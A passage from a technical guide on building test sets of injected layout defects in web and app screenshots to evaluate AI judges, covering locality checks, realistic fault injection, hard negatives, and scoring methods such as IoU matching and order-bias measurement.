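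Parts of an element can appear outside its box. Tailwind's `shadow-lg`, for example, extends about 22 px below a card, and `getBoundingClientRect()` doesn't include shadows. A moved card with this shadow fails the check even when nothing else changes. The experimenter can extend both boxes to cover the shadow, or remove shadows from the clean pages first. Text that overflows its container needs similar treatment.

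### Layout errors that the check excludes

With the union as its region, the check accepts the 4 px transform. It also accepts the 4 px margin in a row of fixed height, but rejects it in a growing row because the outer cards and the heading change too. The rejected version is at least as likely to occur in practice, since a developer who adds a stray margin gets any reflow it causes. Many of the layout errors that people complain about move other elements. For example, a long product name wraps onto a second line and pushes the prices out of alignment, or an image loads without a set height and moves everything below it.

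Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded changes that cause reflow. They wanted to know which individual properties a model perceives, and reflow adds coarse cues that could reveal the edit even if the model didn't notice the property. The gate is the right choice for that question, but it means *DiffSpot*'s results apply to local changes and don't show how a judge handles a page whose lower half has moved.

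The check also affects which elements remain in the test. Increasing the line height of an ordinary paragraph pushes down whatever follows it, so the paragraph passes only if nothing else visible moves, perhaps because it is the last thing in the window or because a taller column beside it sets the height of the row. Fewer paragraphs have room for larger changes. Pairs at 16 px may therefore come from roomier layouts than pairs at 2 px, and a difference in recall between them could partly reflect the layouts. Keeping only elements that pass at every magnitude removes this bias but shrinks the set. Reporting how many pairs the check rejected for each operator and magnitude at least makes the bias visible.

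It is better to use the check to sort pairs than to discard every pair that fails. Pairs with ineffective edits must be discarded, but those with spreading edits can form a second set if the experimenter records every element's box before and after the edit and stores a list of the elements that moved or changed size. In the growing row, the list would include the two outer cards, each 4 px taller, and the heading, 4 px lower. The experimenter then reports recall separately for local and spreading changes.

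Pairs used for testing need a stricter check than pairs used for training. To make training data for UIClip, Wu and colleagues added random noise to margins, padding and text sizes across whole pages, sometimes combining up to three kinds of damage on one page. They don't describe checking where the changes appeared. They assumed that the original was usually better than the damaged copy and that the exceptions would hardly matter among 2.3 million examples. Errors matter more in a test with 100 pairs per condition, where ten ineffective edits would limit even a perfect judge to 90% recall.

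### What to record for each pair

The record should let someone else rebuild the pair and recalculate every result without looking at the images. For the shifted card in a 1280 by 800 px window, with the row centred and starting 300 px from the top, it would contain the following.

| Field | Value for the shifted card |
|---|---|
| Selector | `[data-target="card-2"]` |
| Property | `transform` |
| Old and new value | `translateY(0)`, `translateY(4px)` |
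| Rendered displacement | 0 px across, 4 px down |
| Old box (left, top, width, height) | 480, 300, 320, 200 |
| New box | 480, 304, 320, 200 |
| Other elements that moved or changed size | none |
| Share of pixels changed | 0.25% for the two strips, plus the card's text |
| Result of the check | accept |

The share of changed pixels helps find mistakes, such as a shift meant to be 1 px that altered a tenth of the screen. It doesn't measure difficulty, since Zhang and colleagues found it almost unrelated to recall across their operators.

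The record should contain the complete old and new values. *DiffSpot*'s text operator stored only the first 50 characters of each string. In 96 cases the altered character came later, so the recorded old and new values were identical and the team had to drop the pairs. The record, or a file covering the whole set, should also include the window size, device pixel ratio and browser version.

It is also worth adding a field for the edit that undoes the defect. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che et al., 2026), a benchmark for web coding, uses a language model to insert defects such as overflow and overlapping text into clean sites, then tests whether other models can repair them. Each defect comes with a search-and-replace instruction that exactly reverses it, and a program verifies the reversal. In a test of judges, the experimenter can apply the reverse edit, render the page again and compare the result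 with the clean screenshot. If even one pixel differs, either the record is incomplete or the browser isn't rendering consistently.

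## Keeping injected defects realistic

A pair can pass the locality check and have a complete record but still be a poor test item, because neither requirement covers how the page looks to a person. The defect may be so obvious that detecting it is weak evidence of a judge's sensitivity, or the change may not be a defect.

A defect can be too easy to detect because its magnitude is too large or because of cues unrelated to layout. A patch pasted onto a screenshot can leave a visible edge, and if the defect is always in the middle card, a judge can box that card without examining the layout. One test is to score answers that involve no judgement of layout. For example, a program that draws the same box on every page, where defects are most common in the set, should find almost none of them. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test before using their scoring rule as a training reward. They scored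 several such answers, including a grid of 12 boxes and a single box over the whole screen, and required all of them to score below the true labels.

The opposite failure is a change that does no harm, such as raising every gap in the pricing row from 16 to 20 px. To test for this, the experimenter can mix the altered page with some clean ones, show them one at a time to viewers who don't know what changed, and ask whether anything looks wrong.

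Sun and colleagues ran this test, though with three AI systems as the viewers, on 62 faults in which an icon from another design language had replaced one of the page's own. By majority vote, only 19 of the icons looked out of place. The other 43, such as a back arrow where the phone maker's rules call for a chevron, looked normal. The systems called none of 20 unchanged icons wrong. Their agreement with each other was only moderate to good, and designers have yet to repeat the test. If the vote is right, it is reasonable for a judge to see nothing wrong with those 43 icons, but the scoring counts them as 43 misses.

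### Four ways of making a defect

JitterWeb is the dataset on which Wu and colleagues trained UIClip in 2024. Their crawler opened nearly 300,000 web pages in a browser and ran short JavaScript programs, called jitter functions, to make the pages worse. There were nine of them:

- Two changed colours, by swapping them between elements or adding random noise to their values.
- Two changed text sizes, by swapping them (a subheading might take the size of the body text) or adding noise.
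- Two reduced contrast, by moving the text colour towards the background colour or the reverse.
- One added noise to margins and padding.
- One removed random images, text and styling.
- One changed how elements flow, for example from a row to a column.

The crawler chose the jitter functions for each page at random. Random noise can leave a page looking no worse, and it can even improve one whose text was too small. Wu and colleagues report no human check of their assumption that the original is usually better. The 12 designers they recruited rated other screens, mostly from real apps. On ten pairs that all 12 rated, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team cautions that the jitter functions may not reflect how often each flaw occurs in real apps. For instance, cramped margins may be very common, but only one function produces them.

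In WebCompass, Lei and colleagues use 11 types of defect drawn from more than 200 submissions to V0, an AI tool for web coding, and from related GitHub issues. This makes the types a better guide to real failures than defects chosen because they are easy to script. The team picked 50 web pages by hand, extended each into a site with several pages, and had a language model insert the defects. Seven types affect appearance: occlusion, crowding, overlapping text, misalignment, poor contrast, overflow and distorted proportions. The other four are lost interactivity, semantic errors, nesting errors and missing attributes. These can leave a screenshot unchanged, since a button that stops responding to clicks, for example, usually looks the same. A test of screenshot judges should therefore use only the seven visual types. Because a language model writes each edit, the defects don't come in a controlled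 series of sizes.

Sun and colleagues make each change in the page's code according to a fixed rule. Their main test has 2,158 screens with one fault each, and a separate test covers text layout.

| Family | Faults and their number |
|---|---|
| General | display faults such as missing images, null values and needless ellipses (347), overlap (115), two selected items (111), odd typeface (77), low contrast (66), reordered sections (65), small tap target (48), overflow (47), missing item (44) |
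| Local style | one element with a different icon (188), accent colour (179), surface material (123) or corner radius (86) |
| Transplant | one component from another design system (662) |
| Text layout (separate test) | lone last word or character (73), needless ellipsis (72), touching letters (66), broken word (50), wider letter spacing than similar labels (46), wrapped short label (23), touching lines (20), taller lines than similar paragraphs (17) |

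A local style fault requires at least two elements of the same kind on the page. In one example, a button's corner radius drops from 28 to 9 px while the cards keep theirs at 28 px, so the inconsistency is visible on the page itself. For a transplant, the program copies a component, such as a tab bar, with all its computed styles from a page in another design language into the new page, where the browser lays it out.

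Even with fixed rules, faults of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. The colour faults in the test changed a median of 2.6% of the pixels in the element's box, usually a thin accent inside a large control. Those in the training set changed about a third of the pixels in a much smaller box. The label "changed accent colour" therefore covers two quite different tasks, and telling them apart requires measuring the rendered change.

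### Defects drawn by hand

*UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of phone and tablet screens from 11 Chinese commercial apps. Design experts make its defects by hand in Figma, an interface design tool, to avoid the unnatural artefacts that automated scripts might introduce. To create a needless ellipsis, for example, the designer covers the end of a text with a rectangle in exactly the background colour, then types three dots on top in the same font, size and colour as the original text.

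The objection applies well to the pasted faults that Liu and colleagues used to train OwlEye. Their script covered part of a text with a plain block, drew a second copy of the text slightly to one side, or replaced a picture with a stock "missing image" icon. A plain block stands out against a photograph or a colour gradient, so a model trained on these examples may learn to detect the blocks rather than real faults.

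Traces of editing are much less of a problem when the defect is made in code. When Sun and colleagues change a page, the browser redraws all of it, so there is no pasted patch, and the label is exact. The Figma method is still pasting, though more careful. A skilled designer can probably hide the pasted rectangle from people, but a model might still detect small differences in how the edges of the letters are drawn. Editing the code is better where it is available. The strongest reason to work in Figma is that commercial apps rarely come with their source code, so an experimenter who wants faults on real app screens may have no other option.

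If the judge also reads the code, the way a defect is written can reveal it. In an experiment on automatic repair, Sun and colleagues first wrote each fault as an inline style marked `!important`. The repair model found the faults as often without a hint as when told exactly what was wrong, because the unusual style made them easy to spot. The team discarded the run and rewrote each fault as an ordinary rule at a random place in the stylesheet. DiffSpot's letter-spacing and line-height edits also use inline `!important` styles, which is harmless when the judge sees only screenshots but would spoil the test if the judge also received the source code.

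### Hard negatives, step by step

Local style faults are wrong only because they differ from the rest of the page, so they can be used to test whether a judge is comparing elements. For example, if three pricing cards have the labels "Starter", "Team" and "Business" in the same size, weight and colour, changing the colour of one label is a fault only because it no longer matches the other two.

1. On the clean page, all three labels have normal letter spacing. The correct answer is that there is no fault.
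2. The experimenter adds 0.12 em of letter spacing to "Business" alone. At 16 px, this is 1.9 px per letter, so the label becomes about 15 px wider. The correct answer is one fault, in that label's box.
3. The experimenter adds the same spacing to all three labels. "Business" looks exactly as it did in step 2, but it now matches the other two, and the correct answer is again that there is no fault.

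The page in step 3 is the hard negative. A judge that flags "Business" in both steps 2 and 3 is responding to wide spacing rather than inconsistent spacing, and judges do this often. If a judge flags the label on 60% of the faulted pages and 50% of the hard negatives, its 60% recall mostly reflects a tendency to flag wide spacing. Sun and colleagues' design requires at least three labels for this test, because with two, nobody could tell which label was inconsistent.

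The method doesn't work for every fault. Letters that touch, or a word broken in the middle, are wrong even if every label on the page has the same problem, so Sun and colleagues made hard negatives only for letter spacing and line height, 71 in all. The size of the change matters too. Their wider letter spacing ranges from 0.06 to 0.3 em, and at 0.3 em the letters of a 16 px label are almost 5 px further apart than normal. Three labels spaced that widely may look like a mistake even though they match, so a judge that reports a defect is not clearly wrong. The experimenter should also check that the extra width hasn't pushed a label onto a second line, which would add a real fault to a page that is supposed to have none.

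A judge could pass this test by flagging any element that differs from its neighbours, even though designers often make one element stand out on purpose. Sun and colleagues' training set includes 591 intended differences, such as a selected tab, a badge or a highlighted main button, each paired with a twin in which the same element has a real fault. Such pairs are as useful in a test set as in a training set. On the pricing page, for example, the clean version might give the middle card a coloured border and a "Most popular" badge, while the twin would keep both but let the badge cover the price.

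### Matching faults that occur in practice

Experimenters can use surveys of observed faults to decide which types to inject and how much weight to give each. Liu and colleagues examined 10,330 distinct screenshots that testers had submitted for Android apps in 2015 and 2016. Three of them checked every screenshot and counted a display fault only when all three agreed, which gave 4,470 faulty screens. The last column of the table lists possible ways to produce each fault on a web page.

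| Observed fault | Share | Causes that Liu and colleagues give | Way to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component covers text or another component | 47% | wrong element height, larger font | fix the height of a text box, then enlarge the type |
| Missing image | 25% | wrong path, network failure, oversized image | point the image to a file that doesn't exist |
| Overlapping text | 21% | larger font on a small screen | fix the positions of two texts, then enlarge the type |
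| "NULL" in place of text | 6% | parameter or database errors | replace the text with "null" |
| Blurred screen | 1% | hardware problems | none in CSS |

Testers send in what they notice, so the list probably under-represents small faults. It doesn't include misalignment at all, although misalignment is common on the web. *Fault Localization in Web Applications via Model Finding* (Hallé and Beroual, 2016) describes both overlap and misalignment as frequent, drawing on an earlier survey of more than 90 layout bugs on 35 sites and web applications, including Facebook and Dropbox. One site's elements had fixed positions that suited English text, and the longer French text made two of them overlap. On LinkedIn, an element was out of line by a single pixel.

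Reproducing the cause of a fault gives more natural results than moving an element to where the fault would put it. Suppose a site fixes the height of the pricing card's paragraph at 120 px, just enough for five lines of 16 px text. If a user raises the text size to 20 px, each line is taller and holds fewer characters. The 150-character paragraph from the earlier example now takes six lines of 30 px, or 180 px, and runs 60 px over whatever is below it. Translation can also cause overflow. A 96 px button with 16 px of padding on each side has 64 px for its label. "Save" takes about 32 px, but the French "Enregistrer" takes about 88 px. If the label can't wrap, it runs about 8 px past the edge of the button.

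Defects produced this way are more realistic but harder to control. The experimenter sets the type size or the language, but the size of the overlap depends on the line breaks and often changes in jumps. Many of these defects also move other elements or spill out of the target's box, so they fail the locality check and belong in the separate set for changes that spread.

It is usually better to inject equal numbers of each fault type and weight the results by the surveyed shares than to inject faults in the surveyed proportions. Of 200 faults drawn to match the table, only 12 would be null values, too few to measure recall on that type. Suppose a judge finds 60% of covered components, 90% of missing images, 50% of overlapping texts and 90% of null values. Its unweighted average recall is 72.5%, but weighting by the surveyed shares lowers this to 67%, because the judge does worst on common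 faults.

The main test by Sun and colleagues has a very different mix of faults from the Android survey by Liu and colleagues. Overlaps make up 5% of the test's faults, whereas covered components and overlapping text make up 68% of those in the survey. Almost a third of the test's faults are transplants, which don't appear in the survey. Overall recall on the test therefore doesn't estimate the share of real faults a judge would find. The survey isn't a perfect guide either, since it is ten years old and covers apps written by people. Pages written by language models may fail in other ways.

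A survey of bug reports is also a poor guide to how common faulty screens are. The 43% rate in the testers' screenshots reflects what testers look for. Liu and colleagues found faults on only 18 of the 1,432 ordinary app screens they sampled.

### Whether injected faults predict real ones

Injected faults are useful for training. Liu and colleagues trained OwlEye with and without artificial images, then tested it on screenshots from real testers. Adding the images raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.85. The gain was largest for null values, where F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.83, because the real training data contained only 130 examples of them. Half of the added images were clean screens, so the injected faults may not explain all of the improvement. UIClip's results are less encouraging. It picked the better page in 87% of unseen JitterWeb pairs, but agreed with designers on only 58% of pairs of real app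 screens, where guessing would give 50%. Those pairs showed different apps, often with no defect in either, so differences in taste probably explain part of the drop.

A test has to meet a stricter standard. Judges that do better on its injected faults must also do better on real ones. Sun and colleagues compared 21 judges and variants on their own test and on 600 of OwlEye's real Android screenshots, half of them faulty. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of results, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58 for F1 and 0.91 for false alarm rates.

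The 0.91 comes from comparing how often judges flag clean real screenshots in one collection with how often they flag normal real screenshots in another. It shows that a judge's tendency to raise false alarms carries over from one set of real screens to another, but it isn't evidence about injected faults, because neither group of screenshots contains any.

The relevant figure, 0.58, is moderate and imprecise. If the 21 judges were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, but they are not, because several are versions of the same model. The two F1 scores also measure different things. A judge has to box the right element on the injected faults, but only has to say whether the screen is faulty on OwlEye's screens.

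The ranking also changes at the top. ProofJudge, which Sun and colleagues trained on faults from their own program, leads Gemini 4 Argon by 0.48 to 0.37 on the injected faults but trails it by 0.72 to 0.86 on the real screenshots. Combining the votes of four ProofJudge models raised the score to 0.535 on injected faults and lowered it to 0.66 on real ones. Both results would be expected if part of ProofJudge's skill is specific to how its training faults were made. And since OwlEye's faults are mostly conspicuous, such as covered text and missing pictures, even a perfect correlation would not show whether a judge that finds an injected 4 px shift also finds a real one.

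Software testers have debated the same question for longer. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, published by René Just and colleagues in 2014, examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for code coverage. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants of commonly used types. In 2018, Mike Papadakis and colleagues replied that much of the correlation came from the size of the test suites, since larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults. When they controlled for size, the correlation was weak, although the suites that caught the most mutants still found more real faults.

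A visual judge's readiness to report defects is the equivalent of a test suite's size. A judge that draws eight boxes on every page will tend to find more injected faults and more real ones, and this alone can produce a correlation between the two. Experimenters should therefore compare judges with similar false alarm rates, or at least report the correlation with that rate held constant.

Just and colleagues took their faults from the programs' histories, where the developers' corrections showed what had been wrong. This method is also worth copying for CSS, which many websites keep under version control. An experimenter can search for commits that fix a layout bug and render the page before and after each one. Each commit then provides a real fault, a corrected page and a record of the difference. Even 50 such pairs of pages would be a useful check on a set of several thousand injected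 faults.

### A checklist before testing a judge

1. Have designers rate a sample blind. Each designer sees single pages, faulted and clean in random order, and marks anything that looks wrong. They need written exclusions, and the guidelines in *UI-Lens* are a good model. For example, clipped items in a scrolling list are not faults, and text can overflow a container only if the container is visible. For faults that few designers mark, the experimenter can show both versions and ask which is better. If ten designers choose, nine or more will pick the intact page by luck only about 1% of the time.
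2. Train a simple classifier to find shortcuts. It should try to separate faulted pages from clean ones with the changed area covered in both versions, and all copies of a page should be in either its training data or its test data, never both. With equal numbers of each, accuracy clearly above 50% means that something other than the defect gives the answer away. The source of the images is a common culprit, as it was in the early ProofJudge run described earlier. In a later run, Sun and colleagues added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean, and the resulting model flagged none of OwlEye's faulty real screens.
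3. Put several faults on some of the pages. If every faulted page has exactly one, a judge that stops after its first finding loses nothing. An early version of ProofJudge drew about one box per page, and on 85 pages with two to six faults it found only 4% of them, against 25% for gpt-6.1-sol. The faults should be of different kinds, in boxes that don't overlap, and each should change visible pixels on its own.
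4. Ask people how serious each fault is, for example from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (the page is unusable), and report recall at each level. LinkedIn's one-pixel misalignment and a button that covers a price are both layout faults, but a judge that misses the first and catches the second may be good enough for many purposes. Designers will disagree, so several should rate each fault, and the spread of their ratings belongs in the record along with the average.

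## Asking the judge and scoring its answer

A judge's result on a checked pair depends on both the defect and the question. For the pricing row with its middle card 4 px too low, the experimenter has four main options for what to ask.

| Question | Correct answer | What it measures | Result of guessing | Suits a judge that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the differences between the two versions | The middle card has moved down | Noticing a change | Close to 0% | checks a page against a prototype or an earlier version |
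| Choose the better version | The intact page | Preferring the intact layout | 50% | picks the best of several candidates |
| Box every fault on one page | A box around the middle card | Finding a fault without a reference | 5% for one random element out of 20 | reviews single pages |
| Score each version separately | A lower score for the faulted page | Whether the defect affects the grade | Equal numbers of drops and rises | supplies scores for ranking or training |

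The question should match the judge's job, but the others are still useful for diagnosis. Sun and colleagues drew a red box around a defect and asked what was wrong inside it, and frontier models named the defect in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. If a judge overlooks the low card on an unmarked page but names the fault once the card has a red box around it, its difficulty is probably with searching rather than seeing. (The box also reveals that there is something to find.)

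### Wording and grading a difference list

Zhang and colleagues label the two screenshots as before and after, tell the model that "a change may have been made", and ask for every visible difference, with its location and direction. They also supply a sentence for the model to use if it finds none. They wrote "may" because some pairs contain no change. They reason that if they told the model the page had changed, an answer of "no differences" would contradict the prompt, and many models would name something to comply. They report no figures comparing the two wordings.

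Researchers can measure the effect by running both wordings on the same pairs and comparing recall and false reports. The problem also arises with single pages, where the prompt "find the faults" implies that there are some.

The judge answers in free text, so a grader has to decide whether "the Team plan sits lower than before" matches a record of a 4 px vertical offset. Zhang and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, and give it the record and the answer but not the screenshots. Its instructions include general rules for matching elements (a "card" may also be called a "tile" or a "panel") and a block of rules for the operator that made the change. Each block describes the operator's visible effect, gives examples of acceptable descriptions and lists what counts as a contradiction.

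If a card's padding has increased, the grader accepts an answer saying that the contents have moved inwards, that the card is larger, or that the text takes up more lines. The answer doesn't have to include the word "padding". The grader rejects answers that describe a change in the wrong direction or to an unrelated element. For reduced opacity, it accepts both "lighter" and "darker", because the right answer depends on the background, which the grader isn't given.

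This leniency is reasonable because the judge receives only pixels, which don't show which CSS property changed. But it means a correct verdict shows only that the model detected some visible effect of the edit. A model that reports an extra line of text may not have detected the wider padding that caused it. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the models' failures to an inability to name CSS properties, but their grader doesn't test that ability.

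On a changed pair, the grader also gives full credit to a model that lists ten differences, even if just one is right. Only the no-change pairs penalise invented differences, so the average number of claims per answer is worth reporting next to recall.

Zhang and colleagues checked the grader's verdicts by regrading every answer with two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-VL-397B. Cohen's kappa between graders was 0.92 to 0.94, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three graders ranked the 13 tested models in the same order, even though two of them were also grading their own answers. This agreement rules out the possibility that the original grader was unusual, but all three could still be lenient in the same way.

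For the other check, three volunteers reviewed 477 verdicts alongside the screenshots. At least two agreed with the grader on 97.1% of the verdicts, although one reviewer agreed on only 87.2%. The reviewers saw the grader's verdict and reasoning before giving their own opinion, which probably raised their agreement. All three rejected the verdict in five cases, or 1%. This is closer to a lower bound on the grader's error rate than to the upper bound Zhang and colleagues call it, because a single reviewer siding with the grader excludes a case. The majority vote suggests an error rate of about 3%.

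### Choosing between two versions

A forced choice needs no grader because the answer is either "first" or "second", but the wording of the question can still affect which one the judge picks. If asked "Which page is better?", the judge may choose the page with the lowered card because the offset looks like deliberate emphasis. Asking "On which page is a card out of line?" leaves less room for taste, but it tells the judge what to look for.

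The main difficulty is that many judges favour one position regardless of what is in it. The remedy is to ask about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose a judge answers as follows on 100 pairs.

| Intact page shown first | Intact page shown second | Interpretation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses intact | Chooses intact | Right both times | 60 |
| Chooses faulted | Chooses faulted | Wrong both times | 10 |
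| Chooses intact | Chooses faulted | Always takes the first image | 24 |
| Chooses faulted | Chooses intact | Always takes the second image | 6 |

The judge is right on 84 of 100 pairs when the intact page comes first and on 66 when it comes second. Always showing the intact page first would therefore give an accuracy of 84%, although the judge picks the intact page in both orders for only 60% of pairs. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls this second measure pair accuracy. Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25%, and a judge that always picks the first image gets 0%.

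The judge was wrong both times on 10 pairs, and on most of these it probably detected a difference and preferred the faulted page. On the 30 inconsistent pairs, the position of the images decided the answer, so the judge either detected no difference or detected one that didn't affect its choice.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measures order bias as accuracy in one order minus accuracy in the other, which is 18 points here. This difference can understate the bias because opposite position preferences cancel out. If the judge chose the first image in both orders on 15 of the 30 inconsistent pairs and the second image on the other 15, the difference would be zero even though position decided the answers on all 30. The experimenter should also report the share of inconsistent pairs.

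Measurements on other kinds of images suggest that order bias can be large. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed and 10.5% when it received an identical question again. The 10.5% is a baseline for reversals that would happen anyway. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, Gemini 3 Pro was consistent on 83% to 87% of comparisons across three runs in one order, but its preferences shifted sharply when the order changed. Repeating a question in the same order and taking the majority answer therefore doesn't remove the bias. The figures may differ for web screenshots that are only a few pixels apart, so each judge needs its own measurement.

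A common rule, from the text benchmark MT-Bench, keeps a winner only if both orders agree. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. In the example, dropping the 30 inconsistent pairs would raise accuracy to 60 out of 70, or 86%. The dropped pairs probably have the smallest defects, which matter most for a detection threshold. Counting each inconsistent pair as half right instead gives 75%, the average of the two orders.

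Page order can affect difference lists too, and Zhang and colleagues always show the changed page second. Reversing the order also requires swapping the old and new values in the record, because the correct answer is then that the card moved up.

### Matching boxes to faults

When the judge sees one page, it can show that it found the right element by drawing a box around the fault. The usual measure of the box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area the judge's box and the true box share divided by the total area they cover. Sun and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.5.

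They also match boxes one to one, so each drawn box counts for at most one fault and each fault for at most one box. Suppose the judge draws two boxes around the low card, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, and a third around the heading. One box matches and two are left over. Recall is 1 out of 1, precision is 1 out of 3, and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 0.5. Without the one-to-one rule, a judge could raise its precision by drawing the same correct box several times.

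A fixed IoU is much harder to reach on small elements. The table shows the effect of two ordinary drawing errors.

| Target | Size | IoU if the box is 8 px too far right and down | IoU if the box is 8 px too large on every side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 320 × 200 px | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Button | 96 × 40 px | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Icon | 24 × 24 px | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Both boxes around the icon would satisfy a designer, but neither reaches 0.5. A box of the right size can be only about 4 px too far right and 4 px too far down on the icon and still pass, compared with almost 37 px in each direction on a square 200 px wide. Part of any difference in recall between faults on icons and faults on cards may therefore come from how accurately the judge draws boxes.

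A judge can also detect the fault but box the wrong area. If it boxes the whole row because the cards don't line up, the IoU with the middle card is about 0.32, which passes at a threshold of 0.3 but fails at 0.5. Sun and colleagues scored each judge's answers at both thresholds. The lower one raised Gemini 4 Argon's F1 by 0.06 but ProofJudge's by only 0.02, and it left the order of the judges almost unchanged. ProofJudge was trained on boxes from the same program, so it is unsurprising that imprecise boxes lower its score less. For small targets, it makes sense to have the judge name the element too, and to report how often the name is right but the box fails.

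Answers that a program can't read should be counted separately. Sun and colleagues treat them as reporting no defects, which lowers recall on faulted pages but counts as correct on clean ones. A judge that gives many unreadable answers can therefore seem less prone to false alarms than it is. Qwen3.5-9B, the untrained model behind ProofJudge, gave 282 such answers on 2,765 screens.

### Scores that hardly move

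Many judges in practice give scores, but scores are a coarse measure of sensitivity. *WebMMU* (2025), a benchmark for website understanding and coding, has a model grade generated pages from 1 to 5 on layout, spacing and grid consistency. One point is a quarter of that scale, and few people would deduct that much for a card 4 px out of line. A judge that gives the page 4 out of 5, or 8 out of 10, both with and without the defect may still have detected it but treated it as too small to lower the score.

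The judge may also have seen the defect but not used it in its score. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small judges on pairs of text answers about images, where one answer in each pair described a visual detail wrongly. It also asked each judge about that detail directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to rank the correct answer higher in 30.5% of cases, and in more than half of these (16.4% of all cases) it had answered the direct question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B the figures were 23.5% and 14.1%. The judges failed partly because they relied on the wording of the answers, which can't happen with a bare screenshot, so the result shows only that a judge can perceive a detail correctly and still grade wrongly.

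Scores also tend to bunch together. *GameUIAgent* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o score 49 generated game screens three times, on scales from 1 to 10. The average scores of the three runs were 8.02, 8.03 and 8.06. The intraclass correlation across runs, roughly the share of variation that comes from real differences between the screens, was only 0.555. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 20 screens, the correlation across the three models fell to 0.021, practically no agreement. All three models are old, and the screens were so similar in quality that there was little variation to agree on. A test with injected defects faces the same difficulty, because the clean and defective versions are nearly identical.

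Newer models still differ in strictness. Sun and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave real phone screens an average score of 8.0 out of 10, while gpt-5.6-sol gave the same screens 5.4. A score of 7 is therefore below average for Gemini and above average for gpt-5.6-sol, so only the drop between two versions of a page scored by the same judge is informative.

Rounding can hide small drops in score. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of giving the clean page an 8 and a 30% chance of giving it a 7, while for the faulted page the chances are 55% and 45%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected scores are 7.70 and 7.55. If the experimenter can see the probabilities of the judge's possible answers, they can calculate the expected score directly. Otherwise, they need about 80 scores of each version to distinguish a difference of 0.15 from chance on one pair. Scoring 100 different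 pairs once each takes a similar number of scores and provides more information about the judge, as long as the experimenter subtracts the share of rises from the share of drops. The subtraction is necessary because a judge that gives equal scores on 60% of pairs and varies at random on the rest will still produce a drop on 20%.

### How many faults each question misses

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues compared several of these questions in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026). They introduced errors into text answers about images and into generated images, and people checked each change. They also kept changes that people considered harmless. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The ranges below cover all four judges, with up to four prompt styles for each question.

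| Question | Errors missed in text answers | Errors missed in images | Harmless image edits that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 25–48% | 32–56% | 32–60% |
| Choose the better of two | 12–23% | 18–36% | 65–89% |
| Score with the original as a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% | 64–70% |

Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two outputs because this method missed the fewest errors, but the last column makes that advice less convincing. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original over the edited image in 68.5% of cases when the edit was harmful and 72.9% when it was harmless. It may have recognised which image was edited, perhaps from traces left by the image-editing model, without assessing the damage. Single scores separate harmful from harmless edits only a little better. Gemini's score changed for 53.8% of harmful edits and 45.3% of harmless ones, and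 the measure counts a change in either direction as a detection.

Pages rendered from code have no editing traces, but a forced-choice test still needs pairs in which the change is harmless, such as widening every gap in the pricing row equally. If a judge consistently prefers the original in these pairs too, its success on faulted pairs is weak evidence that it can recognise a fault.

More detailed prompts had a similar effect. Naming the qualities to assess cut Gemini's missed errors in image comparisons from 31.5% to 17.7%, but also raised Gemini's preference for the original on harmless edits from 72.9% to 85.8%. A web judge told to check alignment, spacing and overlap may also report more defects whether or not they exist, so only tests on clean pages and harmless changes can show whether it has improved.

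Khan and colleagues also had another model check Gemini's written explanations for errors that were mentioned but not penalised. These were more common with single scores than with comparisons, but counting them as detections improved the results only slightly. Most of the missed errors were absent from the explanations too. The same check is worth making with a web judge, and it takes little extra work if the judge already explains its scores.

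### Repeat runs and reasoning effort

The same judge can give different results on the same pages. Sun and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Argon twice at its default setting on 138 pages and got F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.25. gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.19 in both of its runs, but the share of clean generated pages it flagged rose from 43% to 50%. An F1 difference of 0.05 between two judges on a set this size could easily be noise. An experimenter should run the whole set at least twice at the same setting and report the spread.

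Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero reduces this variation, but not every interface allows it. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that all their runs used a temperature of zero, and in another that they queried the commercial models at default temperatures. They give no figures for repeat runs, so the random variation in those models' results is unknown.

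Many models also let users set how much they reason before answering. Sun and colleagues tried five levels with gpt-6.1-sol and three with Gemini 4 Argon. No level clearly beat the default or medium setting by more than the difference between repeat runs, and the higher levels took two to five times as long. The test could have missed a modest gain, because it used only 138 pages and identical runs differed by up to 0.08.

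Khan and colleagues found no steady benefit either. When judges scored generated images, medium effort worked best, and when they compared two outputs, more effort generally made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues did find a large gain on their difference lists, where the reasoning version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 12.4 percentage points more pairs right than the ordinary version, but at 30 billion parameters the two versions did equally well. The reasoning and ordinary versions are trained separately, so the gain may not come from longer reasoning alone. The effort level should be recorded for every run, and two judges should be compared at more than one level, since the default may suit one better than the other.

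## Estimating a detection threshold

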